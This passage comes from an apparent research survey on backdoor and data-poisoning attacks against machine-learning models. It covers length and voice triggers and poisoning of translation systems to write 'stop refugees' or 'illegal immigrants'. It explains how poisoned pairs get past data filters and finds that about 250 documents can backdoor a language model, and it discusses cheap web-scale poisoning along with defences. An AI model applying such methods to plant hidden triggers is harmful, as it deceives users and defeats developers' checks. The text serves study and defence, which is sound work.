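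A conversation can cross the length threshold without anyone intending it. In a simulated assistant with access to email, the backdoored model produced a correct command to send the conversation to an outside address in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of the 32 trials above 700 tokens.

Wen and colleagues say that in standard work, including the 2017 paper, a trigger is a change to the input's content, unlike in their own attack. This is true of the 2017 attacks, but the formula in the 2017 definition also allows a trigger based on length. If the key is τ, the set of long inputs, Σ(τ) = {x : L(x) ≥ τ}, satisfies the formula. The definition's requirement of high clean accuracy is harder to meet, because an ordinary test set may contain many long documents. Wen and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on inputs that did not meet the length condition. An owner who also tested long inputs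 would see the failures, so the definition would have to specify which inputs count as clean.

Krčo and colleagues made a person's natural voice the trigger. Their backdoored speech-recognition models replaced whatever that person said with a fixed phrase. The attacker needed two minutes of real recordings plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. For the main target, an actor, the attack worked on 90.2% of new recordings with one model and 97.0% with another. Other speakers set off the backdoor 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. The attack was less reliable for four other actors, with success rates between 49.9% and 67.7% on the first model. For one of them, the speakers with the most similar voices set off the backdoor 10.9% of the time.

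The 2017 formula also covers this case, with the voice as the key and every recording of that person speaking as Σ(k). In the 2017 attack, the attacker or an accomplice wears the glasses, but here the victim activates the backdoor just by talking, so the definition can no longer describe triggered inputs as the attacker's work.

In another version, the model transcribed the target's words but added or removed a "not", which worked in 35.0% of cases. The wrong answer depends on what the person says, so the definition needs something like Gu and colleagues' l(x) instead of a single yᵗ.

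Krčo and colleagues also mention research in which fine-tuning a model is the trigger. The 2017 formula describes how one fixed model responds to different inputs, so it can't cover this case, in which the model changes and the inputs can stay the same.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues left the trigger out of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a language model only on the benevolent goals of a film character who had been a villain in an earlier film. When the prompt set the year to that of the earlier film, the model adopted the villain's goals. It had presumably learned the plots of both films in pretraining.

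The 2017 triple still fits because it leaves out training data. The key is the year, and Σ(k) is the set of prompts that mention it. The target label has to become a kind of behaviour that a person or another model must recognise, since no single phrase counts as success. The 2017 account of poisoning fits less well. Every poisoned example in that paper pairs some version of the key with the target label, even if the glasses are faint. Here no example contains the pair, so a reviewer who searched the fine-tuning data for it would find nothing. A poisoned example would have to mean any example the attacker adds to bring about the behaviour, however harmless it looks. The attacker also gives up some control, because the result depends on how the model generalises from examples that never contain the pair.

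## Translation systems: when the output is a phrase

A backdoor in a classifier changes the whole output, because the output is a single label. A translation has many parts, and an attacker may want to change only one of them. For example, a German report about helping refugees could appear in English as a report about stopping them. If the rest of the translation is accurate, readers who know no German have little reason to doubt it. The translation attack in *BadNL* added the same extra sentence to every triggered output, which a user might find odd. Most later attacks on translation change a word or two.

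### One false phrase

*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls its method a "targeted backdoor attack" and cites the 2017 face-recognition paper for the idea. In its main example, a poisoned system translates "Hilfe Flüchtlinge" ("help refugees") as "stop refugees". The two German words need not be next to each other. The system translates a question about what the EU is doing to help refugees in Turkey as one about what the EU is doing to stop them. It correctly translates a sentence about the human rights of refugees and another about helping immigrants.

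Here the trigger is the German phrase. Xu and colleagues call whatever makes the translation malicious the "toxin", in this case "stop". A toxin can also be an added word. In their second example, "immigrants" becomes "illegal immigrants". To make a poisoned pair, they take a real German sentence that contains the trigger, together with its English translation, and change only the English words that translate the trigger.

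The system still translates the individual words correctly in other sentences because the training data contain correct examples of each. A system that always translated "helfen" as "stop", or always put "stop" before "refugees", would get many ordinary sentences wrong. Only the combination distinguishes the poisoned pairs from the rest, so training favours a rule about the combination. The network in the office-door example learns about the purple glasses for much the same reason.

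As with the *BadNL* translation attack, the 2017 definition fits if the output only has to contain the attacker's phrase. Here, though, the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the source text, because anyone who translates an article about helping refugees sets off the backdoor, usually without knowing it. Besides high accuracy on ordinary text, Xu and colleagues' attacker wants the system to translate the parts of the trigger and the toxin correctly when they appear separately, since a user who looked up "helfen" and got "stop" would notice the problem.

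### Getting past the data filter

Developers of translation systems collect many of their sentence pairs automatically from websites that publish the same text in two languages. The attacker in this study can't change the training data directly, but can publish web pages.

To test whether poisoned pairs would get through the collection process, Xu and colleagues downloaded 48 German news pages about refugees and their English versions from the UN Refugee Agency's website. They inserted poisoned sentence pairs into their copies and ran Bitextor on them, the program used to build ParaCrawl, a large public collection of sentence pairs. Near the end of its process, Bitextor filters out poor translations, and they set this filter to a strict level. They then repeated the test with the original, correct pairs.

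| Length of the English sentence | Poisoned pairs that passed | Clean pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

The filter rejected most pairs, poisoned or not, and rejected the poisoned ones only slightly more often. It measures the overall quality of a translation, which one changed word in a good human translation barely affects. The test started from pages that Xu and colleagues already had, so it doesn't show how often a web crawler would pick up an attacker's pages.

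### When true and false translations collide

Unlike the trigger in the glasses attack, which had no correct label of its own, a phrase has a correct translation, and the training data may contain it many times. The system then has to learn from both correct and false translations of the same phrase, which Xu and colleagues call a collision. Rare phrases are easier targets because few correct examples compete with the false ones. The name of a politician who has only just become known, for example, may not appear in the data at all.

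They first removed this competition by deleting the 33 correct examples of "immigrant" (there were none of "help refugees") before training a German-to-English system on about 197,000 pairs from transcripts of talks. For one of the two triggers, 16 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate above 60%. With 32 pairs, they report a rate of at least 65%. They counted a translation as a success only if it contained the exact malicious phrase.

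Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, got a similar result with the German word for "iced coffee". Once they added more than 30 poisoned pairs to 160,239 clean ones, the system translated the word as "hot coffee" in all 36 test sentences.

Xu and colleagues then added correct examples back to the training data. For "immigrant", adding just 16 doubled the number of poisoned pairs needed for a success rate of about 80%. With 1,024 correct examples of "help refugees", the success rate rose fastest as the number of poisoned pairs increased from 512 to 1,024.

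That suggests that if a phrase has n_c correct examples and n_p poisoned ones, the system might learn to give the false translation with probability n_p/(n_c + n_p). Since it normally outputs the most probable translation, it should output the false one once poisoned pairs outnumber correct ones. The results follow this rule only loosely. With equal numbers of each, the success rate was higher at 1,024 than at 16. A system that has seen a phrase only a few times may not have learned either translation well enough to produce the exact words.

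Ordinary uses of the toxin in the training data can also interfere with the attack. Xu and colleagues tried ten adjectives in front of "immigrants", from "honest" to "impoverished", with 32 poisoned pairs each. Rarer adjectives tended to work better, with a correlation of −0.47 between a word's frequency in the training data and its success rate. Ten words is a small sample, but the direction makes sense, because a system that sees a word mainly in the poisoned pairs learns to use it mainly as the attacker wants.

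Collisions also offer a defence, but only for phrases a developer thinks to protect. The developer can add verified translations of likely targets, such as the names of companies and politicians, which raises the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs.

### A system trained on 30 million pairs

For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues retrained the German-to-English system that won a major translation competition in 2019 on 29.6 million sentence pairs, including 6,356 correct examples of "immigrant". The third column of the table is calculated from these figures and is not in their paper.

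| Poisoned pairs | Share of all training pairs | Share of pairs containing the trigger | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

As with the face photos, measuring the attack as a share of the whole training set makes it look smaller than it is. The poisoned pairs it needs are only 0.007% of the data, but about a quarter of all the sentences that mention immigrants. For a phrase with only a few correct examples, an attack should need far fewer poisoned pairs to reach the same success rate.

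The system produced the false translation more often than the proportion of poisoned examples would predict. With 4,096 poisoned pairs, it wrote "illegal immigrants" 87.3% of the time, even though correct examples were still in the majority. One possible reason is that the poisoned pairs and the test sentences came from the same pool of text, so the test sentences may have resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the correct ones.

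The poisoned system's translation quality, measured by BLEU, stayed within 0.3 points of the clean system's. In the smaller experiments, poisoning improved BLEU on sentences about immigrants. The poisoned pairs are correct apart from the toxin, so they also teach the system to translate such sentences. Xu and colleagues point out that a developer who saw the improvement might trust the source of the poisoned data more.

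Of three designs trained on the talk transcripts, those that translated better were also easier to attack. The transformer had the highest BLEU score (29.6) and was the most vulnerable, while an LSTM had the lowest (25.2) and was the most resistant. Qi and colleagues similarly found that BERT learned their sentence-structure trigger more readily than an LSTM did.

### Poisoning before or after fine-tuning

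Xu and colleagues poisoned one stage of training at a time and found that poisoning the fine-tuning data was much more effective than poisoning the pretraining data. When they fine-tuned the 2019 competition winner on the talk transcripts with 32 poisoned pairs added, it produced "illegal immigrants" nearly 80% of the time. The model had already learned correct translations from tens of millions of pairs, but this gave little protection.

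When Xu and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data and then fine-tuned on clean news commentaries, the attack almost disappeared. The success rate, averaged over attacks that used between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs, never exceeded 3%.

Fine-tuning may protect systems less well in practice than it did in this experiment. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on more data (about 361,000 pairs) than they used for pretraining (about 197,000), but pretraining is normally by far the longer stage. Fine-tuning on that scale erased useful knowledge along with the backdoor. If the commentaries contained four or fewer examples of "immigrant", the system could no longer translate the word properly.

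### Poisoning text in a single language

All of these attacks need sentence pairs. Developers never have enough of those, but they have plenty of text in one language, which they use through a method called back-translation. To improve a German-to-English system, they first train an English-to-German system, run it on ordinary English text, and pair each English sentence with its German translation. They then train the German-to-English system on these pairs. Because people wrote the English sentences, the system learns from more examples of natural English. Any translation mistakes are in the German, which the system takes as input.

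Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, attacked this process. The attacker publishes only English sentences, and the developer's own software translates them into German. In the simplest version, which they call injection, the attacker adds an insult to sentences about a person, as in "reprobate Albert Einstein".

This version is weak because the English-to-German system usually translates the insult too. The resulting pair has the insult in both languages, so it is a correct translation. It teaches the final system to write "reprobate Albert Einstein" when the German contains the insult, which doesn't help the attacker. The attack still has some effect because the system also learns which English words tend to appear together, and "reprobate" now often appears next to "Albert Einstein".

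The second version, called smuggling, exploits translation systems' tendency to omit words. Wang and colleagues inserted "reprobate" before Einstein's name in a sentence that described him as a Nobel Prize winner, then had two commercial systems translate it into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations omitted the word. If the developer's system also omits it, the training pair matches a clean German sentence with an English one containing the insult. Xu and colleagues had to construct such pairs in two languages.

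An attacker can find such sentences by running candidates through a translation system and keeping those whose translations omit the insult but include the name. For some phrases only 2–3% of candidates pass this test, so Wang and colleagues also used a language model to write new sentences around fragments that had already worked.

They compared the two versions using a system trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs and 200,000 English sentences, plus 1,024 poisoned sentences. For sentences about the target, the table gives the share of translations that contained the toxin.

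| Toxin and target | Injection | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| "madman" Van Gogh | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "dopey" Albert Einstein | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "wholesome" cigarette | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat" earth | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Smuggling had no clear advantage in the first three cases. "Flat" and "earth" are much more common than the other toxins and targets, so the attacker faced hundreds of correct examples that only the lopsided pairs could overcome. Injection also worked better when the toxin came just after the name, probably because the system writes from left to right. A word after "Albert Einstein" always follows the same two words, while a word before it can follow almost anything.

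Smuggling was much more useful when the attacker had a smaller share of the data. With five million sentence pairs and five million English sentences, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time using 1,024 injected sentences describing Einstein as dopey, whereas smuggled sentences began to have an effect at 256. The attack was nearly as strong when Wang and colleagues chose their sentences with Google Translate instead of the developer's English-to-German system, so the attacker doesn't need access to that system.

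One defence is to repeat the genuine sentence pairs several times in training, so that the back-translated ones count for less. This reduced the attack's success but did not stop it, and it lowered BLEU by more than 2 points. In the larger system, smuggling still worked 43% of the time when each genuine pair appeared eight times. Giving up back-translation would remove the threat but would lower the small system's BLEU from about 23 to 18.9.

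### Poisoned examples that never mention the trigger

If users complain about the "hot coffee" translation, the developer can search the training data for the German word for "iced coffee" and delete the poisoned pairs. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked for poisoned examples that do not contain the trigger.

They needed an example p that would make a model trained on it produce the false translation. Trying out each candidate by training a new model would take far too long, so they simulated one training step:

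θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_train for its error on training data that include p, and η for the step size. They then measured a second error, L_adv(θ′), which is small if the updated model gives the attacker's translation for sentences containing the trigger, and calculated which change to p would reduce L_adv most.

The search starts with an openly poisoned example and replaces one token at a time until none of the trigger's tokens are left. The results often read strangely. In a test on film reviews, one example meant to make a classifier treat any mention of a James Bond film as positive was "J flows brilliant is great". Fifty such examples made the classifier label 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive, compared with 100% for openly poisoned examples.

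Translation was harder, and Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because each source phrase has only a few acceptable translations and training ties the phrase closely to them. They had to relax their rule and allow "coffee" in the poisoned pairs, though not "iced" or "hot". By repeating their 50 pairs up to 150 times in total, they reached a success rate of just over 40%, or about 15 of the 36 test sentences. Hiding the trigger therefore made the attack much less effective, since about 30 pairs that contained the trigger openly had worked every time.

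This attack also requires the attacker to know more than the 2017 attack did. Wallace and colleagues did not need the victim's parameters, because they calculated their examples on several models of their own and tested them on newly trained ones. But they used the same architecture as the victim and knew something about its training data, while the 2017 attacker knew neither the architecture nor the data.

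They tested defences only on the film-review classifier. One was to read the least natural-sounding training examples first. After reading 622 of the 6,970 examples, a reviewer would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, because genuine film reviews also contain many odd sentences. Another was to start with the examples whose internal representations in the model were closest to those of the misclassified reviews. A reviewer would have found 42 of the 50 this way, but only by reading 1,555 examples and already knowing the trigger. Stopping training early also weakened the attack but reduced accuracy somewhat, and a developer who doesn't know about the attack can't tell how early to stop.

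### Lookalike letters and machine-written sentences

An attacker who controls the text to be translated can use a trigger that nobody would write by chance. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced the first three letters of an English sentence with other Unicode characters that look similar. As with the invisible characters in *BadNL*, the altered word becomes the placeholder for unknown words. The backdoored model then added an attacker-chosen French sentence, about election information on "our" website, before the normal translation. Li and colleagues had in mind an attacker who wants to send readers to a fraudulent site.

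They fine-tuned an existing English-to-French system on 40.8 million pairs. The lowest poisoning rate they tried was 0.05%, which is still about 20,400 poisoned pairs. Even at that rate, the attack succeeded on nearly all of 1,000 test sentences, and BLEU was slightly higher than after clean fine-tuning.

The backdoor also depended on the trigger's position. All the poisoned sentences had their altered characters at the beginning. When Li and colleagues put three altered characters at the beginning of a test sentence, the attack worked 99.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% at a random position and 5.7% at the end. The system had evidently learned to react to an unknown word at the start of a sentence, not to unknown words in general.

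A spelling checker would catch the lookalike letters, so Li and colleagues also tried triggers made of ordinary words. For each English sentence they poisoned, they used a language model to write a different continuation as the trigger, and they replaced the French translation with the election sentence. When a simple LSTM wrote the continuations, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time at 0.5% when the continuations came from a system based on GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI.

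The GPT-2 sentences in the test were about different topics from those in the training data, so the topic can't have been the trigger. The translation system must have learned to recognize something in the way the language model writes, though Li and colleagues could not say exactly what. An attacker may find it hard to reserve a trigger like this for their own use, since someone else's text from a similar language model could set it off by accident.

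For defence, they only outline a test, in which the developer adds triggers of the suspected type to sample sentences and treats the model as backdoored if more than, say, 90% of the outputs are wrong. The developer would first have to know which type of trigger to suspect.

### Filtering the pairs and checking the translations

Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, built a filter against attacks such as those on "immigrants" and "Albert Einstein". It first matches English phrases in the training data to the corresponding foreign phrases. For each common match, it takes some of the English sentences and either deletes words from the English phrase or replaces it with the foreign phrase's most common translation. GPT-2 then scores how natural each sentence sounds before and after the change. If the change often improves the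 score, the filter removes every sentence pair that contains the match.

The table shows average success rates in systems translating into English, without and with the filter.

| Attack | German, no filter | German, filter | Czech, no filter | Czech, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, one word added | 89.1% | 20.0% | 89.3% | 23.3% |
| Sentence pairs, longer phrase added | 83.0% | 41.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
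| Sentence pairs, one word replaced | 57.9% | 40.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |
| Injection, one word added | 34.1% | 5.2% | 38.4% | 12.5% |
| Smuggling, one word added | 63.8% | 10.7% | 63.8% | 32.3% |

The filter hardly affected BLEU. Some of the averages combine complete successes with complete failures. With longer phrases in German, for instance, the filter reduced the success rate of most attacks to around 0% but missed those on "immigrant" and "vaccine".

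Replaced words are hard for this filter to detect because the altered sentence still reads naturally. "We must stop immigrants" is as fluent as "We must help immigrants", and the error is only apparent when someone compares it with the German. In the German data, the filter found just 11.5% of the poisoned pairs with a replaced word. The "stop refugees" attack also replaces a word.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, instead check sentences when someone translates them. Their simplest method deletes each word of the input in turn and translates the sentence again. If removing one word changes the meaning of the translation drastically, that word is probably a trigger. A second method also uses a system that translates in the opposite direction. For an input x with translation y, and a slightly changed input x′ with translation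 y′, the score is

|log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / |x|

where p(x | y) is the probability that the reverse system would turn y back into x, and |x| is the length of the input. If y contains a malicious phrase unrelated to x, this probability is low. Removing the trigger makes the translation normal again, so the probability rises and the score is high. Sun and colleagues found this method effective against all the types of attack they tried, including nonsense words and Qi and colleagues' sentence structures.

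Deleting words is likely to be less informative when the trigger is part of the writer's meaning, because removing "help" from a sentence about helping refugees also changes a clean system's translation. Reverse translation seems more promising, since a system given "stop refugees" is unlikely to produce the German for "help refugees".

### From one language pair to another

Filters that use a language model need a good one for each language they check, and many languages have none. Large translation systems often handle these languages and common ones in a single network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, looked at whether an attacker could poison training data in a language that few people check and affect translations between other languages.

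Their system translated between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil in all 30 directions. They put 1,024 poisoned pairs into the Malay-to-Javanese data and left the Indonesian-to-English data clean. Some of the poisoned pairs had a trigger added to the Malay sentence and a toxin added to the Javanese one. In others, the Malay sentence already contained the trigger, and the toxin replaced its correct translation. The rest were poisoned Indonesian–English pairs labelled as Malay–Javanese.

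The table shows success rates for systems trained from scratch. The last two columns show how many poisoned pairs remained after each of two common filters removed the worst-scoring 20% of the data.

| Poisoned pairs | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English | Left after language check | Left after similarity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added | 17.7% | 22.1% | 13.8% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
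| Word replaced | 39.8% | 34.3% | 13.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Wrong languages | 27.4% | 16.7% | 19.9% | 50.7% | Almost 100% |

The toxin appeared in the English translations of 13% to 20% of Indonesian sentences containing the trigger, although nobody had tampered with the Indonesian–English training pairs. Malay and Indonesian are closely related and share many words. To translate a word, the network can use the word itself, the words around it and a tag that identifies the language. Wang and colleagues think that enough poisoned pairs strengthen the link between the word and the toxin until the network relies less on the context and the tag.

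An experiment with Tamil, the only one of the six languages with its own script, supports this explanation. With poisoned Tamil-to-Javanese data, the attack worked about 90% of the time in that direction and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never worked from English into Indonesian, because a trigger in Tamil script doesn't appear in an English sentence.

Collisions also affected these attacks. With 4,096 poisoned pairs, attacks on Indonesian-to-English translation succeeded 19.3% of the time using nouns that Malay and Indonesian share. They succeeded 32.0% of the time using nouns that exist only in Indonesian, probably because the data contained fewer correct examples of those nouns. Adding more poisoned pairs raised the success rate from Malay into Javanese, but the rate from Indonesian into English stayed at about 20–30%.

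The filters gave little protection. Removing 20% of the pairs at random would leave 80% of the poisoned ones. The language check kept almost all of the poisoned pairs with a replaced word, but it caught about half of those in the wrong languages. The wrong-language pairs also reduced the BLEU score for Malay-to-Javanese translation from 16.0 to 11.2. But the average over all directions did not fall, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

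### Translation by large language models

All these systems were built specifically for translation. Wang and colleagues kept to that design in 2024 because general language models were still worse at translating, especially between less common languages, and cost more to train. General language models also use one set of parameters for all their languages, so a backdoor could in principle spread between languages in the same way. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) studies this spread in large language models and cites the "stop refugees" attack and the attack on back-translation.

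*CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) triggers the backdoor with a paragraph that combines several languages in a particular structure, whatever the words are. The attack worked nearly 100% of the time at a low poisoning rate, both when the model classified texts and when it generated them. Zheng and colleagues also developed a defence based on translation, which weakened the attack but did not stop it.

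## How many poisoned examples are needed, and who could place them

At the door company, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 20 photos. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, it means 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the main experiment below. If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, large models are much harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more data. But if it needs a fixed number of examples, the extra data doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to insert them.

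The early experiments couldn't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training data. Chen and colleagues pasted glasses onto 57 photos in a collection of about 600,000 and never varied the number of clean photos. With six million clean photos, the attacker would still need 57 poisoned ones if the number matters, but 570 if the share matters.

Researchers studying language models mostly assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. For the larger models, this would mean corrupting millions of documents, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objects that experiments based on percentages include amounts of poisoned text that would probably never occur in practice.

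### The 250-document result

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

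Each size of model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, and ran every combination three times. The table shows what share of the training data 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, make up at each size. The last column shows how many documents of the same average length would make up 0.1% of the data, the poisoning rate in an earlier study of pretraining. Most of these figures are calculated from numbers in the paper.

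| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The models learned from the poisoned documents to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this output partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests wouldn't show up at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

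They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 1/500, it is 500. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered an increase of more than 50 a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

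The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both. It also appeared at a similar stage of training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean text. But in the additional runs, the attack worked about equally well when the amount of clean text varied fourfold at a fixed model size, which suggests that the clean text itself has little effect.

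The 250 documents are not directly comparable with the 57 photos, which made the glasses work about 90% of the time. The effect of the documents was measured as an average increase in perplexity, which could come from a mixture of complete gibberish and normal text, so it is not an attack success rate. The experiment also does not show where between 100 and 250 documents the attack begins to work.

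### Counting training steps

In a second test, Souly and colleagues used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at different stages of training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added text that switched from English to German after the trigger. Switching languages is more demanding than producing gibberish because the model has to keep writing sensible text.

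The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. In another experiment, the researchers continued training copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. With the same training settings, each copy learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

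Models also needed more poisoned samples when these were packed densely into the same batches. Each training step processes one batch and then adjusts the model's parameters, and a Pythia batch contains 1,024 samples. About 1,000 poisoned samples therefore affect ten steps if they fill a tenth of each batch they appear in, but only two if they fill half. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, though they did not test this explanation separately.

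An attacker with only a few hundred documents would poison almost as many training steps as documents. If 250 documents fell at random into 143,000 batches, the chance that at least two shared a batch would be only about one in five.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

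attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker who wants a given success rate needs only three or four more poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 than in a set of 1,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so applying this one to much larger datasets would be risky.

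They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching attack passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. With the 1,000-example dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

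An attacker usually can't choose the learning rate and may not know it. The figure of 250 examples therefore applies to one kind of backdoor under particular training conditions, and other attacks may need more or fewer.

### What the result leaves open

The largest models in these experiments were much smaller than today's leading ones. If 250 documents were also enough for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as in the largest training set tested, they would make up about 0.000004% of its data.

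The outputs were also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex rule for stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more examples.

Planting a backdoor may take fewer examples than making it last. Pythia switched to German less often as training on clean text continued, and almost never did so after the researchers fine-tuned it to answer German questions in English. But some backdoors can survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a backdoor with a more harmful output persist in a 4-billion-parameter model. They had some success even at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the gibberish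 experiment.

### Why more clean data may not help

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, offer a mathematical reason why the amount of clean data can be irrelevant. A tiny classifier illustrates the idea. Suppose it looks at three pixels, computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. The third pixel is in a corner that is dark in every clean photo, like the one in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment, so x₃ is always 0. The weight w₃ then has no effect on any clean photo. A million more clean photos would still not show what w₃ should be, but a few poisoned ones with a bright corner and a false label would push it towards the value the attacker wants.

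Manoj and Blum call this kind of spare room "memorization capacity". Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, h* the classifier that is always right, and D the distribution of normal inputs. The capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that can be given any labels without affecting normal behaviour. More exactly, for every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ, H must contain a classifier h with

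h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr(h(x) = h*(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D.

For a backdoor, at least one of these groups must consist of inputs carrying a trigger that the attacker is able to add. If such a group exists, there is a trigger for which the attack needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of

m ≈ (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier then gives the attacker's label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of triggered inputs. VC(H), a standard measure of how flexible the classifiers are, is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

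The number of clean examples, N, does not appear in the formula. As N grows, the poisoning rate m/(N + m) approaches zero, but the attack still works. Manoj and Blum also prove the converse, that no backdoor can meet their definition if the capacity for triggered inputs is zero. For example, a linear classifier has zero capacity when its normal inputs fill the available space, because any change to its decisions would also affect some normal inputs.

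The theorem explains why the share can shrink, but not why so few examples are enough. VC(H) is usually enormous for large neural networks, so the formula would give a number far above 57 photos or 250 documents. That number is sufficient in general, but a particular attack may need far fewer examples.

The assumptions also differ from the conditions of ordinary language-model training. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers with two labels and a learner that chooses the classifier with the fewest training errors, and they assume that some available classifier makes no errors. A language model predicts one of many tokens and never fits all of its training text perfectly.

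Still, the theory helps to reconcile the 250-document result with Xu and colleagues' attack on the word "immigrant", in which correct translations in the training data counteracted the poisoned ones. A constant number of poisoned examples is plausible for a trigger that hardly ever occurs naturally, but not for a common word. Doubling the training data would probably double the number of correct examples of a common word too, so the attacker would need more poisoned ones.

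### From an insider to anyone with a website

The insider in the 2017 paper had to add five copies of one photo, or between 57 and 115 photos for many of the glasses attacks, which someone on a data-collection team could plausibly do. The GPT-3.5 experiment used a similar number, 50 to 90 examples. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data. An attacker could get a job with one of these contractors, although researchers have studied this route less than attacks through the web.

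Pretraining data come largely from the public web, so an attacker doesn't need access to the developer's staff or computers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how someone could get chosen material into widely used datasets. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images separately. Some of the domains in those addresses expire, and whoever buys them can change the images that later users receive.

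Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. The table shows how much of each of six datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The image counts are calculated from the shares, which are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Total images | Share available for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
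| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |

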